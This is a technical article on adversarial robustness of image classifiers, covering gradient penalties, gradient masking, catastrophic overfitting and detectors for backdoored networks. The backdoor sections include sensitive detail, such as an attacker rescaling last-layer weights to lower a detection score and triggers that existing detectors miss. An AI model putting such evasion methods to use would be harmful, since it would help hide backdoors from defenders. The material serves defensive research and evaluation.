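With a perturbation budget of four gray levels, training with a gradient penalty achieved 92% of the accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as long per batch. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight gray levels, the penalty gave 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was higher (77.7% against 69.8%).

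This is good evidence that training for small gradients causes robustness. It doesn't show that the small gradients alone protect the network, because the penalty also reduced the curvature of the loss around each image. One measure of curvature, the largest rate at which the loss gradient changes with distance, averaged about a million for the ordinary Swin-B and 0.79 for the penalised network.

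The gradient's direction seems to matter too. The largest entries of the gradient tend to lie along the edges of objects in robust networks and in flat areas in ordinary ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin-B so that its logit gradients lined up with the edges in the image. The training objective did not depend on the gradients' length, although training may have shortened them anyway. This network had 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at four gray levels.

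### Why the penalty failed with ReLU

Earlier gradient penalties, including the one Seck and colleagues used on digit classifiers, had given much weaker results. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) measured 12.8% accuracy under a four-gray-level PGD attack for a CIFAR-10 network trained with a penalty on the loss gradient. An adversarially trained network reached about 65%.

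Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference to the activation function, which is smooth in Swin Transformers. To isolate its effect, they replaced every ReLU in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape, and briefly retrained the network to recover its accuracy. They then applied the same gradient penalty to all three versions. With ReLU, clean accuracy fell to 16.9% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.8%. With GELU and SiLU, clean accuracy was 60.3% and 61.8%, and accuracy under attack was 30.0% and 30.6%. Adversarial training worked about equally well with all three functions, giving 31.6% to 33.4% accuracy under attack.

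To reduce the penalty, training has to compute how the input gradient changes with the weights. Consider a neuron that contributes a × max(0, wx + b) to a logit. While the neuron is active, it contributes aw to the logit's slope. A slight change in b leaves that slope the same, so the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero. Lowering b far enough switches the neuron off and removes its slope, but backpropagation through the penalty misses this because the slope changes in a jump. With GELU, the slope changes gradually with b, so the derivative captures the effect. Adversarial training avoids the problem because it needs only the loss at the perturbed image, not the derivative of a gradient.

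Gradient penalties can work in ReLU networks, since the CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used ReLU and responded well to them. But their attacks changed pixels by only 1.3 gray levels, and networks may be harder to train with a penalty strong enough for larger attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training could collapse even in smooth networks unless they used an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and began with a very low learning rate. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from the training setup rather than from ReLU.

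### Attacks beyond the linear range

The encoders measured in 2026 departed from the linear prediction before perturbations reached one gray level. Why, then, does the gradient norm predict the success of attacks at 1.3 or four gray levels?

One explanation is that ranking networks requires much less accuracy than predicting a single response. The ImageNet figures fit this well. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the linear prediction was 5 to 40 times too large for a change of about one gray level in the most sensitive direction. The mean gradient norm of the ordinary Swin-B is 104 times that of the adversarially trained one. Even if the linear prediction were 40 times too large for the ordinary network and exact for the adversarially trained one, the ordinary network would still be more sensitive.

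The explanation also implies that gradient norms should fail to rank networks whose norms are close, as happened with two versions of Swin-B. The gradient-penalised and adversarially trained versions have the same mean Euclidean gradient norm, 0.31, but the adversarially trained one was more robust. Its lead was 0.4 percentage points for perturbations of one gray level, 1.2 for two and 4.5 for four. (The lead at one and two might have been larger if the adversarial training had used smaller perturbations.) The gradient norm at the image thus matched the two networks' behaviour under small perturbations, but was less informative for larger ones.

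Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed both networks along the path of a PGD attack to find where the networks diverged. Very close to the image, the penalised network had the lower loss. Further along, its gradient grew faster, its curvature rose sharply and its loss overtook that of the adversarially trained network. A measurement covering the whole neighbourhood of an image did distinguish the two networks. The researchers perturbed images at random by up to four gray levels and measured how far the loss departed from a straight line. The average squared error was more than twice as large for the penalised network.

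Tolerance for error doesn't easily explain the tight curve on CIFAR-10, where networks with similar norms also had similar vulnerability. At 1.3 gray levels, this requires the errors of the linear prediction to be small, or to be similar in networks with similar norms. They could be small because these networks were much smaller than the encoders in the 2026 measurements and may have been more linear. They could also be similar because the networks shared an architecture and a dataset, and every defence discouraged steep slopes or large rises in the loss, which may have reduced the slope and the curvature together. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

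Gradient size tracks vulnerability less closely among more varied networks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022), a preliminary study, compared CIFAR-10 networks that used many kinds of defence. It apparently used only about 200 test images, so small differences mean little. The study measured gradients by their Euclidean norm, and its attacks could change each pixel value by up to eight gray levels.

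| Network | Mean gradient norm | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.068 | 43.0% | 0% |
| Strong Jacobian penalty | 0.025 | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| FGSM training, successful | 0.024 | 33.5% | 26.0% |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 0.397 | 73.0% | 0% |
| PGD training | 0.020 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.022 | 76.0% | 39.0% |

The Jacobian-penalised network, the successfully FGSM-trained network and the published defence Adversarial Interpolation have almost the same gradient norm, but their accuracies under AutoAttack are 10%, 26% and 39%. Differences in clean accuracy explain only part of this, since the first two have similar clean accuracies of 63.5% and 67.0%. The gradient norm can therefore distinguish a well-defended network from an ordinary one, but it is a poor guide to which of two defences is better.

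### Small gradients from saturation

A network can also have small gradients without being robust. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are too small or misleading to reveal nearby adversarial examples. The simplest cause is a saturated softmax, which makes the loss gradient nearly vanish when the network is confident and correct.

The ordinary ResNet-50 in the ImageNet comparison may be a case of this. PGD failed on 0.25% of the images, or about 25. The mean gradient norm was 0.030 for these images and 3,021 for the rest. AutoAttack, limited to the same perturbation size, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, so the images on which PGD failed also had adversarial examples within four gray levels.

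Such a small gradient is compatible with a nearby class boundary. Suppose, for example, that the network has one serious rival class, a margin of 11.5 and a margin gradient whose absolute values add up to 3,000. The rival's probability is then about 0.00001, so the loss gradient has a norm of about 0.03. But the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is 11.5/3,000 ≈ 0.0038, or about one gray level.

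Saturation may not fully explain why some images resisted PGD. PGD uses only the signs of the loss gradient, which are usually preserved even when the gradient is tiny. The attack might have failed because some gradients were exactly zero, or because it needed more than ten steps. In the two ordinary Swin networks, the images that resisted PGD had mean gradient norms of 546 and 286, and AutoAttack succeeded on all of them, so something other than saturation must have protected at least some of them from PGD. In the adversarially trained networks, most images that resisted PGD also resisted AutoAttack. For Swin-B, 59.25% of images resisted PGD and 56.16% resisted AutoAttack.

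Saturation can even give the more vulnerable of two networks the smaller loss gradients. Gomes found that an undefended ResNet-18 had a mean loss-gradient norm of 0.25 on test images but only 0.0001 on its training images, all of which it classified correctly. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero on both sets. A network trained on FGSM examples had a norm of 0.0039 on the training images, about 40 times as large, but kept 62.5% accuracy on them under AutoAttack.

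In the extreme case, rounding makes the gradient exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma et al., 2025) reports this in networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One network gave an image logits of 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" should have been about e^(−97.8), or 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit arithmetic loses full precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and the computer rounded the probability to zero. The two probabilities were then exactly 1 and 0, the same as the correct label, so the gradient of the loss was zero at every pixel. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a nonzero gradient.

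A gradient-based attack can't start from a gradient of zero. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a ResNet-20 that had learned only from clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles. An iterative attack on the usual cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 100%, even when the attack could change every pixel by the full range. Such an attack can turn a filled bubble into a blank one, so the 100% accuracy can't reflect robustness. When they replaced the loss with the difference between the two logits, the attack reduced accuracy to 50% when it could change each pixel by up to 64 gray levels, and to 0% at the full range. At eight gray levels, accuracy remained 100% with either loss. A network can therefore have masked gradients and also resist small perturbations, at least the ones tested.

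Lee and Chandrakasan reported zero gradients in ordinary image classifiers five years before Mahmood and colleagues, who believed they were the first to see them in networks without defences. Lee and Chandrakasan avoided the problem by computing the loss as if the second most likely class were the correct answer. That class has a low probability, so the loss is large and its gradient is usable. For a network trained on small ImageNet pictures, this reduced accuracy from 19.8% to 3.4% under an FGSM attack that changed each pixel value by up to four gray levels.

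Masking can also distort comparisons between networks. In another of their experiments, a network 16 times as wide as the baseline seemed 10.1 percentage points more robust under PGD. After they corrected the attack for zero losses and for the abrupt behaviour of ReLU, the advantage fell to 0.4 points. The same kind of correction only changed the PGD accuracy of the network with the gradient penalty from 12.80% to 12.79%, so its robustness, though small, was apparently real.

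### Step-like and jagged loss surfaces

Gradients of reasonable size can still give an attack a poor direction if they change abruptly over short distances. FGSM computes its direction from the ReLU neurons that are active at the original image, but the perturbation switches some neurons on and others off. In a small CIFAR-10 network, Lee and Chandrakasan found that a step of eight gray levels switched 7.7% of the ReLU neurons. It also changed which value was largest in 20.6% of the max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several values.

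They did not change the network but computed the attack's gradients as if these functions were smooth. For one classifier of house numbers, this lowered accuracy under FGSM from 49.7% to 39.7%. Under PGD, accuracy fell only from 4.1% to 3.8%, presumably because PGD takes smaller steps.

Some defences produce much rougher surfaces. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a 2024 defence, makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise to them, and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. For each class, it ranks the layers' adjusted scores and outputs the third highest. The gradient therefore depends heavily on whichever layer is third, and can jump when a different layer becomes third. The defence withstood AutoAttack well, and attacks on it produced recognisable features of the target class, which many people take as a sign of robustness.

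Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss over a plane in input space, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was spiky. It became much smoother when they used the same random noise for every evaluation, though a large dip remained that could trap an attack. Averaging the loss over many random draws also showed a more regular surface.

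An attack designed for this network replaced the third-highest score with the plain average across layers and averaged gradients over many draws of the noise. The resulting images also fooled the original network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 11%, compared with 61.8% under AutoAttack, with changes limited to eight gray levels in both cases. So gradients that look meaningful to a person don't guarantee robustness, even though training for edge-aligned gradients improved it in Swin-B.

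### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can produce a misleading loss surface even when nobody designed it to. Single-step adversarial training uses FGSM examples because they take much less computation than multi-step examples. Sometimes it fails suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to nearly zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumps and may exceed accuracy on clean images. One network that Gomes tested, trained on FGSM steps of 16 gray levels, classified 71.0% of clean images correctly, 88.5% after an FGSM attack of that size and none after a PGD attack.

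Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, varied the length of the FGSM step used on such a network, which had trained on steps of eight gray levels. Its accuracy dropped sharply at a step of two gray levels but was unexpectedly high at six. The network had learned to answer correctly around the distance where the training examples lay, but not at every shorter distance. An FGSM attack of the usual size jumps over these errors, but a multi-step attack finds them.

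For small perturbations, FGSM training is equivalent to a gradient penalty. For larger ones the two differ, which makes catastrophic overfitting possible under FGSM training. The loss can rise steeply near the image and fall again by the end of the FGSM step, so it is low at the FGSM example. A gradient penalty would discourage this because the loss is steep at the image itself. This explanation is consistent with results from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who trained Swin-B both ways. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse, but FGSM training did after 43 epochs. By epoch 57, the FGSM-trained network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.8% under a 100-step attack.

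Catastrophic overfitting makes the gradient norm large, unlike saturation, which makes it too small. In Gomes's comparison, the collapsed network had a mean norm of 0.397, about 17 times that of a network trained on FGSM steps of the same size that did not collapse. The norm would have correctly indicated that the collapsed network was vulnerable, although its accuracy under FGSM suggested it was robust.

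Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign as an earlier warning. It is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at the start and end of the FGSM step. If the loss surface is flat or evenly sloped, the gradient doesn't turn and the cosine is 1. For small turns, the cosine is below 1 by about half the square of the angle. Training already computes nearly everything needed for both gradients, so PertAlign adds almost no computation. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

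Their training method, SORA, uses a related measure to set the length of the next step. It divides the slope at the end of the step by the slope at the start, both taken along the step, and shortens later steps when this ratio falls. It also chooses a random step length for each pixel value, so that the network can't adapt to one fixed distance. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at eight gray levels, compared with 0.4% for plain FGSM training and 1.9% for each of two established remedies. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the two remedies also avoided collapse, and SORA beat the better one by only 1.4 percentage points.

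### Tests for gradient masking

Researchers compare several attacks whose results should follow a known order, because different kinds of masking disrupt that order in different ways. An attack using a loss based on logits should do no better than one using cross-entropy unless the probabilities have saturated. In the ballot experiments, changing the attack's loss reduced one network's accuracy at four gray levels from 16.8% to 0%.

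Raising the perturbation budget is another way to test whether an attack is working. Accuracy should never rise with the budget, since a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. For the same ballot network, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 16.8% at four gray levels to 64.7% at 16, which only a failing attack could cause. With no limit, an attack should always succeed, because it can turn every image into the same uniform gray. Adversarial Interpolation failed this check in Gomes's tests, keeping 4% accuracy under unlimited PGD. Feature Scatter, another published defence, passed by falling to 0%, even though PGD had overstated its accuracy at eight gray levels (67.5%, compared with 39% under AutoAttack).

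A gradient-free attack uses only the network's outputs, so it should not beat an attack that also has the gradients. One gradient-free attack reduced the network trained on 16-gray-level FGSM steps to 1% accuracy, whereas FGSM had left it with 88.5%. A gradient-free attack provides much weaker evidence when it fails than when it succeeds. Gomes also tested a network whose training had limited the size of each weight update. At eight gray levels, the gradient-free attack left it with 41% accuracy, PGD left it with 11.5%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 0%.

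Plotting the loss along the gradient's direction can help explain such discrepancies. The loss typically rises quickly and stays high in an undefended network, while it rises slowly in a robust one. In the networks with catastrophic overfitting, Gomes found that the loss rose sharply and then fell rapidly.

Researchers can also test the attack itself. Zhang and colleagues did this for *Ensemble everything everywhere*, using a method from Zimmermann and colleagues. They retrained only the network's last layer, which guaranteed that every image had an adversarial example within the perturbation limit, and then ran the defence's original evaluation. It found the example only 60% of the time, so its failure to find them on the unmodified network was weak evidence of robustness. Attacks can also overstate a network's vulnerability. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, a bug allowed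 perturbations up to ten times the limit. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

The gradient-penalised Swin-B needed tests for gradient masking more than most networks, because its training directly reduced the size of the gradients that many attacks follow. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found no sign of masking. The network's accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the allowed perturbation grew. Its accuracy was 63.6% on adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network, and 54% on examples made from its own gradients. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered its accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding attacks with other losses lowered it by 0.08 points.

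## What gradients and noise reveal about a backdoor

A gradient-based attack can find an adversarial example because the gradient at an ordinary image usually points roughly towards one, even when it gives a poor estimate of the distance. A backdoor may produce no such gradient, as in the two-pixel classifier, and a defender then has to look for its effect elsewhere.

### A backdoor that the clean gradient misses

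Suppose a classifier has a hidden unit that adds 20·ReLU(s − 8) to the logit of the target class, where s is the sum of nine trigger pixels with values between 0 and 1. The trigger turns all nine pixels white, so s is 9 and the logit rises by 20, enough to overcome most margins. On a clean image with s = 3, the unit is inactive, and the derivative of its output with respect to every pixel is exactly zero. Brightening any one pixel alone wouldn't reveal the unit either. If each of the nine starts at 1/3, even turning seven of them white brings s only to 7.67, still below the threshold of 8.

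Random noise can activate the unit because it moves all nine pixels at once. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each pixel, without clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1. The nine noise values add up to a random number with standard deviation 3σ, and the unit activates when this number exceeds 5. With a = 5/(3σ), the probability of activation is 1 − Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average rise in the logit is

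20 × [3σφ(a) − 5(1 − Φ(a))]

where φ is the normal density. The table gives the results for three noise strengths, along with the average slope of the logit at the noisy images.

| Noise strength σ | Probability that the unit activates | Mean rise in the target logit | Mean slope at each trigger pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 14 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 193 | 8.7 |

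The gradient at the clean image predicts no rise in any row. The true average rises because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Noise that raises s far enough increases the logit, while noise that lowers s leaves the logit unchanged, so the effects don't cancel.

At σ = 10, unclipped noise often pushes the trigger pixels far above 1, and the unit adds about 440 on average when active, compared with 20 for the trigger itself. If the pixels were clipped to between 0 and 1, the unit could add at most 20. It would also activate for only about 0.2% of noisy images, again assuming that each trigger pixel starts at 1/3.

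### Noise drives images towards the target class

Erichson and colleagues observed this kind of drift in trained networks. In a demonstration with four classes, they added a 3-by-3 patch to 10% of the training images and relabelled those images as class 0. They then took one image from each of the other classes, increased the noise from σ = 0 to σ = 10, and averaged the logits over 200 draws. In a network without a backdoor, the average logits barely moved. In the backdoored network, they moved towards class 0, which the researchers call a "sink" for noisy images. Under a linear approximation the average change would be zero, so the drift must come from nonlinear behaviour such as the activation of a trigger unit.

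To find the trigger's location, they computed gradients at the noisy images instead of the clean ones. For each pixel position (i, j), they recorded the largest derivative over all classes k and colour channels c:

ḡ_ij = max over k and c of ∂Z_k/∂x_ijc, evaluated at x + ση

Here η is a draw of noise with standard deviation 1. They call the result an implicit gradient map, by analogy with implicit methods for solving differential equations, which use the slope at the end of a step instead of the start. In the toy classifier at σ = 2, about one noisy copy in five would have a slope of 20 at all nine trigger pixels, and the unit would add nothing to the gradient in the other copies. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet with a patch trigger in the lower right corner, the map's values were largest at the patch.

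That map is striking, but it is weak evidence that the method works in general. Erichson and colleagues did not turn it into a score, or count how often the trigger stands out and how often a clean network's map also has a bright spot. The map also uses the gradients of individual logits instead of margins, so adding the same function to every logit could hide the patch or create a false one.

### The titration score

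To detect backdoors, Erichson and colleagues used the titration score, which needs no gradients. It is the share of noisy inputs for which the largest softmax probability exceeds a threshold γ. The name comes from chemical titration, in which a solution is added little by little until a reaction occurs; here the experimenter increases the noise level σ and plots the score against it. Scores were nearly identical whether the noise was added to real images or used alone as the input, so the method works without data. Each score took less than two seconds to compute.

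The scores below are for γ = 0.95, with pure noise as the input and a 3-by-3 patch as the trigger.

| Network and dataset | σ | Score without a backdoor | Scores with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9% to 96.6% (five networks) |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6% to 99.9% (five networks) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0% to 99.9% (five networks) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8% and 99.9% |
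| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6%, 99.9% and 99.9% |

Every backdoored network scored well above its clean counterpart. Fifteen more networks, with a watermark across the image as the trigger, all scored 100%. (One of the WideResNet entries must contain a misprint, because it gives a score of 97.1% at γ = 0.95 and 99.1% at γ = 0.99, and a stricter threshold can't raise the score.)

The score does not measure how well the trigger works. All three PyramidNet triggers succeeded on 99.8% of images, but the network whose target was class 3 scored only 43.6%. Among the CIFAR-10 ResNets with watermark triggers, some triggers succeeded on only about 82% of images, yet those networks scored 100%. Making the patch brighter didn't always raise the score. On MNIST, doubling the patch's intensity raised the score from 65.9% to 96.6%, but doubling it again lowered the score to 72.5%.

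There is better evidence that the score depends on a working backdoor. Erichson and colleagues trained networks with fainter and fainter triggers while keeping the number of altered images fixed. Below a certain intensity, the networks no longer learned to respond to the trigger, and the titration score fell steeply at about the same intensity. Altered training data alone therefore did not produce a high score.

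The single toy unit cannot explain scores near 100%, since its chance of activating stays below one half however strong the noise is. Convolution may explain the difference. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, and a 3-by-3 patch fits into a 32-by-32 image in 900 positions. If noise has even a modest chance of resembling the trigger at each position, it will almost certainly do so somewhere. The experiments did not test this explanation.

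### Choosing the noise strength

Erichson and colleagues looked at the titration curves and then chose each σ so that the clean and backdoored networks differed greatly. Their choices ranged from 3 to 100. A defender who has a suspicious network but no clean version of it can't choose σ this way.

The choice matters because strong enough noise should make almost any ReLU network confident. Once the noise pattern is fixed, increasing σ moves the input along a straight line. Each logit changes slope only finitely many times along that line, and after the last change its slope is constant. Unless two classes tie for the highest final slope, the probability of the class with the highest slope approaches 1. A high score at a single σ therefore doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor. The defender has to know how quickly the score of a comparable clean network would rise.

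The experiments give little evidence of how much clean networks vary, because the tables contain 35 backdoored networks but only five clean ones. The variation could be considerable. Erichson and colleagues plotted curves for a clean ResNet-18 at several stages of training and found that its score rose faster with noise early in training than later, so a clean network whose training ended early might look suspicious.

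An attacker could also lower the score by dividing the weights and biases of the last layer by a constant. With two classes, a margin of 4 gives a confidence of 98.2%, which is above the 95% threshold. Dividing by 2 halves the margin and lowers the confidence to 88.1%. The predicted classes stay the same, although a user might notice that the network has become less confident on ordinary images. Stronger noise would restore the high score, which is another reason to examine the whole curve.

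### Noise within the pixel range

*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) used a noise test as a baseline, and it was less successful. They gave each network images whose pixel values were random integers from 0 to 255, and trained a simple classifier to recognise backdoored networks from the resulting logits. On 900 clean and 900 backdoored MNIST networks, the test worked well when the backdoored networks' training data had one poisoned image for every two clean ones. With one poisoned image for every hundred clean, the classifier's accuracy dropped to almost 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The test was also unreliable on traffic signs and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs.

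Two differences from titration may explain the weaker results. First, the noise stayed within the normal pixel range, where it is much less likely to resemble a bright trigger. In the toy classifier, for example, nine independent pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 add up to more than 8 only once in about 363,000 draws. Second, the backdoors affected images from only one source class, so the networks may have responded to the trigger only when it was combined with features of that class, which noise lacks.

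Kolouri and colleagues got much better results by optimising the input patterns together with the classifier. They measured success by the probability that the detector ranks a random backdoored network above a random clean one. This was close to 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on traffic signs and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet. But the optimisation needed hundreds of example networks, which the defender has to train or obtain from someone else.

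Several later detectors also need no data and use random noise as input, often to start a search. For *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), Yu, Fang and colleagues assembled more than 5,000 backdoored networks with 20 types of trigger, and they report that existing data-free methods detected less than 64.08% of them. Those methods differ from titration, so the figure is only indirect evidence about titration, but it suggests that results from a few networks and triggers may not hold for a wider range.

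Training can implement a backdoor in several ways, which is part of the difficulty. The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as w_k·f + b_k, where f is the list of the image's features and w_k and b_k are the weights and bias of class k. If the trigger changes the features by δ, it changes the margin of the target class t over class j by (w_t − w_j)·δ. Yu and colleagues found that some backdoored networks had unusually large weights for the target class, while one had an unusually large bias instead. A large bias favours the target class for every input, including noise, so a network's predictions on noise could shift towards the target class even if the noise never resembled the trigger.

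### Simple triggers and subtle ones

Patches and watermarks are among the easiest triggers to study, because the same pattern appears in every triggered image. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, compared 14 attacks, including some whose triggers bend the image slightly, apply a photographic filter or combine ordinary objects. For most of these attacks, they identified the neurons most active on triggered images and added Gaussian noise to those neurons' inputs. They then fitted a straight line relating the changes in the inputs to the changes in the outputs. A fit of 1 would mean the line explains all the variation in the outputs.

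For the standard patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the fit was 0.99, compared with 0.47 for a clean network. The toy unit is similar in that it is exactly linear once active, although it contributes nothing to the gradient before that. The fit was lower for a slight warping of the image (0.82), a wave-like stripe pattern (0.77) and a combination of ordinary objects (0.68). These backdoors may therefore respond to noise quite differently from the patches in the titration experiments.

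The same work tested three detectors that reconstruct triggers. All three flagged the CIFAR-10 network with the standard patch but missed the networks with the warping, the stripes and the combined objects. They also missed a patch that varied from image to image, although its fit was 0.99, so a linear response did not guarantee detection. The training procedure may matter as much as the pattern. When Zhang and colleagues used the warping trigger without the special training that normally accompanies it, the fit rose to between 0.93 and 0.95, and both detectors they ran in that test found the backdoor.

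### NeuronInspect

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) looks for signs of a backdoor in gradients at clean images. The defender needs the network and a set of clean images, but no triggered images. For each class, the method computes a heatmap of the logit's gradient, discarding negative values during the backward pass. The heatmap for the backdoor's target class should highlight the trigger's location whatever the image shows, while the heatmaps for other classes should follow the objects in the image.

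The method calculates three numbers from the heatmaps of each class, and expects all three to be small for the target class:

- **Sparseness** is the sum of the heatmap's absolute values. It is small when few pixels stand out, but also when the gradient is weak everywhere.
- **Smoothness** is the sum of the absolute values of the heatmap's second derivatives across the image. It is small when the highlighted pixels form a compact area.
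- **Persistence** measures how much the heatmaps of different images disagree. The method marks each pixel as highlighted or not and combines the maps with the exclusive-or operation. For two maps, this counts the pixels where they differ. With more maps, it counts the pixels highlighted in an odd number of them, so three identical maps would not score zero.

A weighted sum of these numbers gives one value per class. The anomaly index of a class is how far its value falls below the median, divided by the median absolute deviation of the values. The method flags a class as a likely target if its index is above 2.

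Whether this would find the toy backdoor depends on how the backward pass discards negative values. In ordinary backpropagation, an inactive ReLU blocks the gradient, so the gradient at a clean image would not reveal the backdoor. Some heatmap methods let positive values through whether or not the neuron is active. These would highlight all nine trigger pixels, but their output would not be the true gradient of the logit.

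In the original tests, NeuronInspect identified every backdoor. On MNIST, its index was 1.77 for a clean network and between 3.64 and 6.67 for networks with triggers of one to 16 pixels. On traffic signs, it was 1.34 for a clean network and between 3.04 and 4.03 for 20 backdoored networks with triggers from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels. Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for a small trigger for each class, missed all four of the largest triggers. It took 557 seconds to check the 43 classes of traffic signs, while NeuronInspect took 54.

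The success depended on combining the three measures. On one of the traffic-sign networks, the combined index was 4.03, but sparseness alone gave 1.73 and smoothness alone gave 1.36, both below the threshold. Persistence alone gave 2.9 and flagged the target class, but it also wrongly flagged two others. Relative to smoothness, sparseness and persistence were each weighted ten times as heavily on traffic signs as on MNIST. Huang and colleagues give no rule for choosing these weights on a new dataset.

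A later comparison reversed the result. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a common platform for testing attacks and defences, and trained ten backdoored networks for each attack and setting. NeuronInspect's average index for the true target class ranged from 0.41 to 1.28 across eight attacks, below the threshold of 2. Even the highest average was lower than the index Huang and colleagues had measured on their clean networks. Neural Cleanse exceeded the threshold for six of the eight attacks, but took about 1,800 seconds per network, compared with 46 for NeuronInspect.

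Any of several differences between the two sets of experiments could explain the failure. Pang and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and larger networks, and their standard trigger was a 3-by-3 patch, smaller than any of the traffic-sign triggers. Weights tuned on traffic signs may also have worked poorly on the new networks. But a defender who does not know the trigger or have similar networks for tuning would face the same problem.

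### Gradients at triggered images

The toy backdoor is easy to see when the trigger is present, because the unit is active and the target logit has a slope of 20 at each of the nine trigger pixels. Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, use this fact to find the altered images in a training set. The defender needs the network and its full training set, including the poisoned images, but doesn't need to know which images are poisoned or have a separate clean set.

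A simplified classifier shows why the logit's slope with respect to a trigger pixel should be large. Each of d ordinary pixels has an average value of η for one class and −η for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier averages these pixels and is about 99.8% accurate if η = 3/√d. A single trigger pixel has to outweigh their combined evidence. If its value exceeds its neuron's activation threshold by m, its slope has to be more than η/m, while each ordinary pixel has a slope of 1/d. The trigger pixel's slope is therefore more than 3√d/m times as large, which is about 166 times for 3,072 ordinary pixels and m = 1.

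In real networks, Chan and Ong found that individual gradients were too noisy to show the trigger, even at poisoned images. They therefore combined the gradients of all the images labelled as the target class. Suppose that a share ε of these images is poisoned, and that each poisoned image's gradient contains the same signal μ. Every gradient also contains random noise with variance v in each coordinate. After centring the noise at zero, the average of the gradients' outer products, zzᵀ for each gradient z, is

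Σ = ε μμᵀ + vI

where I is the identity matrix. Along μ, this matrix has the eigenvalue ε‖μ‖² + v, while in every perpendicular direction the eigenvalue is v. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue therefore points along the trigger signal.

This can work even when the noise hides the signal in each gradient. In the experiments, 10% of the images in one CIFAR-10 class carried the trigger and the target class's label. These 500 images joined the target class's own 5,000, so ε is about 0.09. If v = 1, the noise in a gradient with 3,072 entries has a length of about 55. A signal of length 10 would be hard to see in any one image's gradient, but it raises the eigenvalue along μ from 1 to about 10. Along μ, the gradients of clean images centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of poisoned images centre on 10.

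The choice of label in the loss also matters. If the label is the target class t, softmax saturates on a triggered image and the loss gradient nearly vanishes. If the label is instead the image's original class b, the gradient is close to ∇Z_t − ∇Z_b, the gradient of the margin that the trigger has to produce. Chan and Ong found that the original class gave the strongest signal, and they used this to identify which class was the original.

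They tested nine pairs of original and target classes on CIFAR-10, each with two triggers, one that changed a single pixel and one that overlaid a faint image on the whole picture. The method identified both classes correctly in all 18 cases. It found 84.4% to 100% of the poisoned images and correctly passed at least 96.8% of the clean images in the target class. Activation clustering, which looks for two groups in the outputs of a late layer, found anywhere from 6.4% to 97.4% of the poisoned images. After retraining on corrected data, the single-pixel triggers worked at most 6.1% of the time.

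These results cover only fixed triggers on one dataset. Zhang and colleagues later tested activation clustering on a wider range of attacks. It detected every image with a standard patch but none with reflections or combinations of ordinary objects as triggers. Chan and Ong did not test these last two kinds of trigger, which may not leave one common signal in the gradients. Their method also requires the training set, which a user who downloads a trained network usually doesn't have.

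## Backdoors that local analysis misses, and what is used instead

The toy backdoor adds nothing to the input gradient at a clean image, because its hidden unit is inactive there. An obvious next step is to compute second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes with the image.

### The input Hessian

The input Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂x_i∂x_j, and it adds a term to the Taylor approximation:

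L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

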